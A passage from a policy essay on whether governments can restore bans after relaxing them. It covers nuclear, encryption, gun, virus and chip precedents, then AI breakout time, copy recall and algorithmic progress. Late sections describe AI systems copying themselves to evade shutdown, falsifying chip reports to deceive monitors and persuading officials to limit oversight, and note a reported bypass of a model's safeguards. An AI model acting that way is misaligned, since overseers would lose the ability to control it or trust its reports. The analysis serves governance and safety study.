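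Brazil's experience also suggests that a country can own a machine without knowing how to make one. In 1954 the Allied authorities in occupied Germany stopped a German firm from selling Brazil three small centrifuges. Brazil got them a few years later, once Germany could decide for itself. But in 1960 the American commission's director of classification told Congress that the Brazilians did not know how to build more.

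Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges never built a bomb. Kemp attributes this to politics, since many had alliances and trade they did not want to lose. Such restraint is possible when a few dozen governments hold a capability and can bargain with one another, but it would be much less dependable if millions of private people held it.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States treated exporting strong encryption much like exporting weapons, though it never banned Americans from using it at home. It gave up most of that control in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Programmers could post the source code of freely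 available encryption software online if they emailed the government the address or a copy. Foreigners could build products from that code without American review. Embargoes on a few countries stayed in place.

Encryption software had already spread abroad, despite the controls, before the United States relaxed them. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In October 2000, American officials loosened the rules again so that American companies would not lose out when the European Union eased its own (Federal Register, 2000).

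Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, so anyone could read and reuse their code. Such products would be hard to withdraw. For example, when the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, at least three successors based on its code carried on, in France, Germany and Tanzania.

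Schneier and colleagues concluded that any national law requiring companies to build in access for the police would be ineffective, because sensible criminals would switch to foreign products. The survey supports only part of this. It shows that alternatives existed, and the list was incomplete, so there were probably more. But the researchers collected many entries from readers of Schneier's blog and judged the quality of foreign products largely from their advertising. They did not measure how many people used each product, or how many would switch if a popular one became less secure.

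British policy has since provided a partial test. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's online storage on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the contents even if a court orders it to. The British government secretly gave Apple a notice requiring it to keep the ability to help investigators, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. A British tribunal confirmed in November 2026 that the notice existed (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

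The British government thus removed strong encryption from a service that millions of people use, through one company with a great deal to lose in Britain. It had no comparable hold over the successors to TrueCrypt, which British users could still install to encrypt files before uploading them. How much this matters depends on how many criminals take this extra step. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not change services just because they learned that the police had access. That is at least plausible for people who use whatever came with their phone, but much less so for spies or organised gangs.

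In the United States, controls on code also face a constitutional obstacle. Courts in California and Ohio have treated encryption source code as protected speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, though other challenges to the export rules failed. A law against publishing model weights could well face a similar challenge, and a court would then have to decide whether a file of numbers is speech or a machine.

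### Gun files and gun kits

American gun control allows a closer comparison of files and objects because governments tried to restrict both within a few years. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes home gunmaking, posted digital weapon designs on its website at the end of 2012. A person with a suitable 3D printer could use them to make gun parts, or in some cases nearly a whole gun. The company took the files down in May 2013 at the State Department's request, after people had downloaded the design for its plastic pistol about 100,000 times in two days. The department argued that putting a weapon design online amounts to exporting it.

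Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the courts refused to let it publish while the case went on. In 2018 the government abruptly settled. According to *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), the State Department approved the files for unlimited distribution on July 27, and eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. On July 31, the day before the company planned to put the files online, Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington blocked the release. The settlement contained no explanation of why the department no longer believed its earlier warnings about terrorism and assassination. A later ruling struck down the release, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The Commerce Department has since taken over the control and requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files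 online.

The court stopped the release on the company's website within days, but many people had saved the files in 2013 and continued to share them. Lasnik answered that publishing the files on a well-known public site could still do harm, even if a determined searcher could find a copy elsewhere. That seems right, since making something harder to find reduces the number of people who use it, especially casual users. But the order covered only publication that would reach foreigners, and within weeks Defense Distributed was selling the files to American customers by post.

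A different kind of home-made gun was a much larger problem for the police. Companies sold kits of nearly finished parts that a buyer could assemble in under half an hour. The kits did not legally count as guns, so they required no background check or serial number. Police in California recovered nearly 11,000 of these "ghost guns" in 2021. They made up more than 18% of all recovered crime guns that year, up from under 1% in 2016. One manufacturer, Polymer80, accounted for more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns found at American crime scenes between 2017 and 2021 (The Trace, 2024).

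A US federal rule that took effect in August 2022 treated kits for building guns at home as guns. Companies could still sell them, but had to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. Sales fell sharply, and by 2024 Polymer80, which sold the kits, had effectively closed. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. The kits had no large following among hobbyists, and modest requirements on a few sellers were enough to ruin the business.

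The effect on crime is less certain. Recoveries of ghost guns in California fell by more than 23% between 2021 and 2023, while recoveries of ordinary guns stayed fairly stable. In Baltimore, ghost gun recoveries fell by a third, from 516 in 2022 to 347 in 2023 (The Trace gives 25%, which does not match its own counts). They fell by 8% in both Philadelphia and New York. But New York had already recovered 382 by late 2024, compared with 400 in all of 2023, so the decline there may have stopped. California and several other states had also passed their own laws, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of those laws from that of the federal rule.

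National figures are less encouraging. The federal firearms agency, ATF, counted 1,629 ghost guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to *Number of ghost guns recovered at crime scenes has surged since 2017*. Its total for the seven years was 92,702. The Trace puts the count through 2021 at more than 37,000, which leaves at most about 28,000 for 2022. The steep growth therefore seems to have stopped in 2023, but the count did not fall much. Better reporting by local police may have raised the counts. A quick fall was also unlikely, because the new rule did nothing about kits that people had already bought, and a gun can last for decades.

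Printed guns remained a small part of the problem even though governments could no longer control their designs. Researchers in Switzerland and Canada examined more than 180 reports of 3D-printed guns in crimes worldwide and found only eight cases where someone had fired one (The Trace, 2025). News and police reports will have missed some cases, and printed guns have improved. Still, while kits were on sale, most criminals had little reason to learn to print a gun.

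The gun rule's success may not carry over to AI. The rule worked because the uncontrolled alternative was worse than the controlled product and took more effort to make. Someone who has already downloaded a banned model doesn't need an alternative, because they can keep using the model.

### Research on dangerous viruses

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu experiments. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but hardly ever spread from one person to another. The experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of this research is harmless, and the dispute is over the small part that might produce a pandemic.

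American officials first tried to control the results. In December 2011 a government advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending off the final manuscript. But nobody found a workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them, and in March 2012 the board changed its mind. By the end of June the journals had published both papers with the mutations listed.

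Controls on the laboratories were more effective. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended this work for a year in 2012, much as biologists had paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review for risky proposals. The groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had permission to resume their flu work by early 2019.

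On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which restored a pause on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. It also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. By July the NIH had suspended dozens of projects. The White House science office missed its 120-day deadline for writing the new policy, so for a time laboratories did not know exactly which research the ban covered.

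In both 2014 and 2025 the government could act quickly because it was paying for the research and knew where it took place. But a funding pause does not bind privately funded laboratories, and American rules have little effect on foreign work paid for with foreign money. A group in Harbin, China, published its own experiments with hybrid flu viruses in 2013. Neither pause removed the papers from 2012, so a scientist who could no longer get a grant to repeat Fouchier's experiment could still read how to do it.

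American scientists finished publishing the genetic sequence of the 1918 pandemic flu virus in 2005 and used it to rebuild the virus. The US government then added the rebuilt virus to its list of select agents. Laboratories may hold it only if they register, pass inspections and have their staff vetted, but anybody may still download the sequence.

That arrangement works only as long as turning a sequence into a virus is difficult. A Canadian team showed how much easier this had become when it assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, and published the method in 2018. Much of the remaining control therefore rests on the companies that make DNA, which can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Executive Order 14292 called for stronger rules on these checks. As with centrifuges, officials who could no longer control the information tried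 to control the equipment and materials needed to use it, and better tools gradually made those easier to get.

### AI chips sold to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the US government tightened the limits to cover one of these, the H800, and Nvidia designed an even slower chip, the H20.

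Policy then changed direction several times within a year. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing speed, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications, and capped sales to China at half the number of the same chips sold in the United States.

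Nvidia's accounts show that the April restriction took effect quickly. In the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, the company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It also wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders that it no longer expected to sell. Few attempts to restore a control on information have produced such an immediate result. But the government had no practical way to recover the chips that had already gone to China.

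The effects of the later loosening are harder to judge. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security worries and hoping to help Chinese chipmakers. For some months, this pressure partly replaced the American ban, so low sales in that period are poor evidence of what would happen if both governments allowed the trade.

Smuggling also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that small, valuable objects are hard to track once they leave the factory. Still, 140,000 chips is far fewer than a large open market would supply, and smugglers charge more and offer no repairs.

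DeepSeek's V3 model shows how chips sold while controls are relaxed can cause a problem that later controls cannot fix. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and published the weights in December 2024. The American government could stop further sales of the H800, and DeepSeek's chips will eventually wear out, but copies of the model are now on computers all over the world. A government that plans to permit chip sales and stop them later if necessary has to account for the models that buyers could train and publish in the meantime.

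### What the new controls could reach

Across these cases, renewed controls worked better on equipment, materials and institutions than on published information. Nvidia's shipments stopped, Polymer80 closed, Apple withdrew a feature and laboratories suspended experiments. The Virginia centrifuge reports, the successors to TrueCrypt, the gun files and the bird flu papers all stayed in circulation.

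The division between objects and information is only approximate. Centrifuge secrecy worked for about fifteen years for designs that a few hundred people knew, but failed for designs already in print. Ghost guns are physical objects, but nobody can recall tens of thousands of them from buyers whose names no one recorded. The American reclassification rule is closer to the real distinction, because it depends on whether officials know who has the information and can reach them. Model weights would meet that condition if they were only on the servers of three licensed companies, but not after a public download or an undetected theft.

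Even the successful controls mostly stopped new supply and left existing stocks alone. This can be enough when the stock is small or wears out, but it helps much less with published model weights.

After information has spread, people still need equipment to use it, which also gives a government some protection. That protection can shrink, as it did for centrifuges when machine tools improved and for viruses when DNA synthesis became cheaper. Better algorithms would weaken a restored limit on AI chips in the same way.

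Five well-known cases are weak evidence for a general law, and they may not be representative. People write histories of secrets that escaped, and newspapers cover bans that end up in court. An agency that recovers a document from its only two readers leaves almost no record, because the reclassification rule requires it to work quietly. Four of the cases also mainly concern American policy, and the United States has unusual protections for speech and guns. None of the cases is a perfect test. For example, the United States never tried to restore its old encryption export rules, and centrifuge research had been open in several countries, none of which had first lifted a ban.

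Governments had more success restoring limits on nuclear testing, a less often cited case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history that October, and the Americans soon resumed as well. Less than two years later the three governments agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and none of them has tested a weapon in the atmosphere since. France continued such tests until 1974 and China until 1980, since neither had joined. The weapons laboratories kept what they had learned from the tests of 1961 and 1962, but the treaty could work without removing that knowledge because it prohibited large explosions in the open air, which only a handful of governments could carry out and which other countries could detect from thousands of kilometres away.

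## How long a relaxation can still be recalled

Governments could still ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere nearly two years after testing resumed, partly because no new country had tested a weapon in the meantime. A government that permits public downloads of an AI model may lose its chance to change course within days. The *recall window* is the time after a relaxation during which it remains recallable. Its length depends on a race. While the capability spreads, the government has to notice that something is wrong, decide to restore the ban and then enforce it. The relaxation is recallable only if

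time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce < time for the capability to spread beyond reach.

Suppose rivals would need twelve months to copy a newly licensed technology, a legislature would need four months to pass a new ban, and inspectors would need two months to carry it out. Any harm must then be discovered within the first six months for the ban to take effect before rivals have the technology. Competitors have recently taken three to seven months to publish AI models about as capable as the best closed ones. If a new ban still took six months, the government would have at most one month to discover the harm.

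Nuclear inspectors already work with a similar condition. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces a rule of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Under the rule, detecting missing material should take roughly as long as a state would need to turn it into bomb components, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. That assumption is cautious, but the rule leaves no time to respond, because inspectors may detect the loss only when the components are finished.

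### Breakout time in the Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed more time for a response. Its negotiators measured this time as *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. Before the agreement, Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges and a breakout time of two to three months, according to the Obama White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*. The agreement cut the centrifuges to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and capped the stockpile of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, these limits together raised breakout time to at least a year for more than a decade.

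The year was based on an estimate of how fast governments can act. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that it was meant to give other countries enough time to organise a response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By March 2022, Iran's breakout time was as little as a week. State Department officials judged that returning to the limits would lengthen it, but not to the original year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* similarly notes that Iran could dilute or ship out its uranium and remove the centrifuges, but would keep what it had learned from using them and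 from enriching uranium to 60%. Negotiators would therefore have needed tighter limits to get the full year back.

Breakout time covers only the uranium, and making a working bomb takes further steps that are easier to hide. It also assumes that Iran would use plants it had declared to inspectors, whereas American intelligence agencies long thought a secret plant more likely. With a secret plant, other governments might not start to respond until much of the year had passed.

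Recent events have made this weakness worse. Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, which presumably slowed any breakout. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). It has also not let them into another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that it declared in 2025, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Without these inspections, others would take longer to notice a breakout.

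### A breakout time for AI

A proposal from September 2026 would set the limits of an AI pause in the same way. Regulators would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team, starting from the best permitted models, would need to build a system that could take control from humans or help somebody cause mass deaths. They would then lower the permitted capability, or the number of chips anyone could hold, until the estimate was at least two or three years. The margin is large because the estimate would be rough. If regulators aimed for three years and were wrong by a factor of three, they would still have one year. They would also have to tighten the limits whenever somebody leaked a better training method, perhaps by ordering developers to delete their strongest models.

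By this standard, a government considering a relaxation has to look beyond the harm a newly permitted model could do by itself. A harmless model also shortens the recall window if it helps engineers build a dangerous one faster.

Breakout time depends heavily on whether countries keep their AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that still had its chips and renounced the MIRI agreement might build a dangerous system quickly. If countries scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. They rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

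An AI breakout time would be much harder to calculate than a nuclear one. Physicists know how much work it takes to enrich a kilogram of uranium, but nobody knows how much more computation or research separates today's models from a catastrophe. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that there are no clear points of no return, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are continued progress in algorithms, the arrival of new methods for building AI, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI systems that can operate without people. Barnett rates company lobbying and states' refusal to accept inspectors as reversible. These ratings are one researcher's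 judgement, but they fit the historical cases, in which governments regained control of institutions more easily than of information.

### The chance of finding every copy

Once a model's weights have spread, an enforcer may have to find every copy. If there are N copies and the enforcer finds each one independently with probability q, the probability of finding them all is q^N. If q were 99%, which would be a remarkable success rate for any police force, the enforcer would have about a 90% chance of finding all of 10 copies, a 37% chance for 100 and a 0.004% chance for 1,000. To have a 90% chance of finding all 1,000, it would need a q of about 99.99%.

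Real searches would not be independent, so assuming that they are could understate or overstate the chance of finding every copy. If all 1,000 copies are on one cloud company's servers, inspectors with a 99% chance of getting full access to that company have a 99% chance of finding them all. A seized list of customers could have a similar effect. But a raid on one owner can warn the others, who may hide their copies or make new ones.

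Some copies are also much harder to find than others. If inspectors are certain to find 990 of 1,000 copies but have no chance of finding the ten that an intelligence agency has hidden, the average chance of finding a copy is still 99%, yet the chance of finding them all is zero.

The harm from copies that a recall misses depends on what the model can do. If it mainly helps small-time fraudsters, removing 99% of the copies would probably prevent most of the harm. If one person could use it to start a pandemic, missing ten copies would be a serious failure, and their owners could make a thousand more in an afternoon.

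Even an unpublished model may exist in more copies than its developer's licence suggests. Barnett points out that developers normally train a frontier model with many copies of its weights on different chips, and save more copies during training. An employee could have taken one before any inspector arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a state that had deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to a rival.

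### When training becomes too cheap to monitor

A re-ban can also fail after every copy is gone, if somebody can train a new model with so little compute that nobody notices. Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP when the government lifts the ban, and the re-ban monitors training runs from 10^22 FLOP, as the MIRI draft would. The requirement has to fall a thousandfold before such a run escapes monitoring. If it falls threefold each year, the historical rate in the MIRI draft, this takes log(1,000)/log(3), or about 6.3 years.

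More recent estimates of the rate are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho includes gains from better training data and from post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. At tenfold a year, the capability can no longer be monitored after three years.

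Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The simplest way to estimate the rate of improvement is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with progressively less computation, and fit a line through them. But developers often keep their training computation secret, and models soon reach the top of most tests, so the line may be based on only a handful of models. Some fits have produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The alternative is a more elaborate statistical model, which needs more assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that this could have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

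MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls, which is close to what a government needs to know after a relaxation. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it found a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it combined the results for different capability levels. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. A commenter on the full version objected that the result is driven by a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which later models could match easily because their developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The objection is a good reason to distrust the 60-fold figure as a general rate, though the computation needed for a capability really can fall very quickly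 when the first model to reach it was wasteful.

Other evidence points to much slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that help much more at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), experiments that retrained older designs explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9% a year, was independent of scale. If someone with a small cluster could use only the scale-independent gains, a limit on computation would hold for generations.

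The table applies each rate to the same thousandfold fall.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Where the rate comes from | Time until the capability escapes monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | Gains independent of scale, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Nearly 80 years |
| 2-fold | Low end of the ranges from Epoch AI and MIRI | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Historical rate used by Scher and colleagues | 6.3 years |
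| 10-fold | Best guess from Epoch AI | 3 years |
| 20-fold | Expected catch-up rate from MIRI | 2.3 years |
| 50-fold | High end from Epoch AI | 1.8 years |
| 200-fold | High end from MIRI | 1.3 years |

A government would be unwise to plan on the first row. It comes from experiments with small training runs, and the results depend on extending the trend across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress. Three years is a more sensible central estimate, and there is a real possibility that the time is less than two.

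The window may also close before the requirement reaches 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft leaves sixteen-chip clusters unmonitored, and one of these running at half speed performs about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A training run of that size would be illegal without approval, but nobody would be monitoring the cluster. An owner willing to train for a year could reach the capability once the requirement had fallen fortyfold. That would take about 3.4 years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or 1.6 years if it fell tenfold a year, plus the year of training.

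Inspectors could try to keep up by lowering the limit on how large a cluster people may run unmonitored. The limit would fall from sixteen chips to a single H100 in about two and a half years if it were cut to a third each year, or in fourteen months if it were cut to a tenth. After that, they would be inspecting ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

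### Checking whether people obey limits on research

All of these rates come from years when thousands of researchers were free to look for better methods. A renewed ban that stopped most of the research would slow the fall and leave more time to recall the relaxation. It would be hard to enforce, because an experiment can leave far fewer physical traces than a data centre.

According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert researcher eventually needs more chips to learn which ideas are worth keeping, and becomes easier for inspectors to notice.

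People may be easier to track than experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could reward whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does by paying them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. International inspectors might also have a right to search any site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes this right, but no country has ever used it.

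Companies still running permitted models would face closer checks. An AI system could read their code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors could also review every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. Somebody who secretly discovered a better algorithm would have trouble using it on a large monitored cluster, but these reviews would not stop them from using it on a hidden one.

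Scher informally estimates that making the research illegal would cut the effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, three years of progress would take thirty years at 10% of the effort. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers who carried on might concentrate on the most promising ideas. The estimate is also speculative, but even a much smaller slowdown would give a government valuable time.

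These checks work best while research depends on people. Once AI systems can do most of it, a hidden group needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and may have no employees who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers. Scher therefore lists preventing the development and spread of such models as one way to enforce a research ban. A relaxation that let them spread could weaken any later research ban, even if the models did no direct harm.

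Scher also warns that officials could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greater if inspectors monitor researchers' devices and conversations than if they only protect whistleblowers.

### What a powerful AI enforcer could add

A powerful AI system could shorten every stage of the response. It could read inspection reports and monitor millions of chips at once, instead of waiting for an annual review. If a government had set the conditions for a re-ban in advance, the system could act within minutes of a violation, though this would leave people little chance to correct a false alarm. It could also search more thoroughly. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance of finding each copy from 99% to 99.99% raised the chance of finding all 1,000 from almost zero to about 90%.

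The surveillance needed for that could be extreme. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a future technology lets small groups destroy civilisation, societies will probably need much stronger global governance, as well as policing that can stop almost every attempt before it succeeds. His example of such policing is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and human officers review anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of global output.

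A government could build the panopticon and leave it switched off until an emergency, which would greatly shorten the time needed to enforce a re-ban. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and notes that building the system creates a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. He recognises that a tyrant could use it, and does not propose building it now.

Cameras would not be enough to enforce a ban on AI, because a person training a forbidden model looks much the same as one playing a computer game. The enforcer would have to see what computers are doing and what people store on them, which encryption would make difficult without access to the devices themselves. If dangerous models ran only in registered data centres, the enforcer could avoid most of this intrusion by monitoring chips and the companies that own them. Once a model can run on a home computer, the enforcer has to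 search private files to find it.

An AI enforcer might also be easier to bring back than a human agency. When a government closes an inspectorate, the staff find other jobs and their skills fade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that people can store an AI system exactly and restore it later, using error correction to keep the copy intact. A government could therefore suspend its enforcer during a relaxation and restart the same system years later. The restored system would still have the skills to enforce the old ban, but it might face opponents that emerged after it was switched off.

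### When the enforcer can no longer win

An AI enforcer keeps its advantages only while it is stronger than the systems it has to control. Relaxing the ban to allow better medical software might leave that lead intact, but allowing general-purpose systems as capable as the enforcer could end it.

Some of these systems might hide. Barnett describes models that could obtain their own computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. If such a model were also catastrophically dangerous, even shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground might not stop it, since some data centres, for example, are shielded against such pulses. The number of copies in the earlier calculation would keep growing while the enforcer searched, and the copies would be trying to avoid being found.

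Others might resist by breaking into the monitoring system or persuading officials to limit it. A system that can falsify reports from chips could deceive an enforcer that depends on them. The government might then believe it still had time to restore the ban after it had lost the means to do so.

A rival could also be strong enough to refuse a re-ban. The long-lived AI-run institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe depend on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to establish them and giving them enough power to defend themselves. A relaxation that let a country or company build an equally powerful system would remove that condition. The government could still order a re-ban, but the enforcer would have to negotiate with the rival or fight it.

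Upgrading the enforcer whenever its rivals improve might preserve its lead, but people would have to trust a more powerful system after each upgrade. Checking that it still followed instructions could take longer than the rivals' next advance. Without upgrades, the government would have to restore the ban before anyone finished a system that could defeat the enforcer, possibly before the relaxation had caused any harm.

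## Ways to permit use without giving up control

A government that lifts a ban and then watches for harm is betting that it can act faster than the technology spreads. It can improve its odds by controlling how people access the technology. For example, a company can use an AI model without having a copy of it, and a laboratory can study a dangerous virus without letting it leave the building. These arrangements let the government withdraw permission later, but most of them still release something it cannot recall.

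### Hosted access

The host of a model can screen requests and answers with smaller AI systems called classifiers, keep records and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model by shutting off access, and it has no copies to track down unless somebody has stolen the weights.

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to recall two models in this way. Anthropic had kept its first Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at hacking. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries got access to it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security weaknesses. On June 9 the company released two new models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),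 but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an export licence before it could let any foreign national use either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. They were off by midnight, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from a Washington think tank.

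Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and calls the facts murky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's legal grounds were a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require licences where an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such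 as China and Russia.

Anthropic objected that people could get the same capability elsewhere. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic added that if a narrow gap in the safeguards justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier model, since every safeguard in the industry has such gaps.

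Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its models back. Even if the results are right, they cover only what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Officials could reasonably fear that somebody would widen the gap in those safeguards, though no tester had found a general way past them. Most of what the recall took away from attackers was probably available elsewhere that week, but the recall also removed the risk that they would soon get much more.

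The Commerce Department restored access to the models in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more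 than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### What the suspension did and did not recall

The government took three days from the launch to notice a problem and decide what to do, and Anthropic took less than seven hours to carry out the decision. The government moved this fast partly because it skipped steps. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

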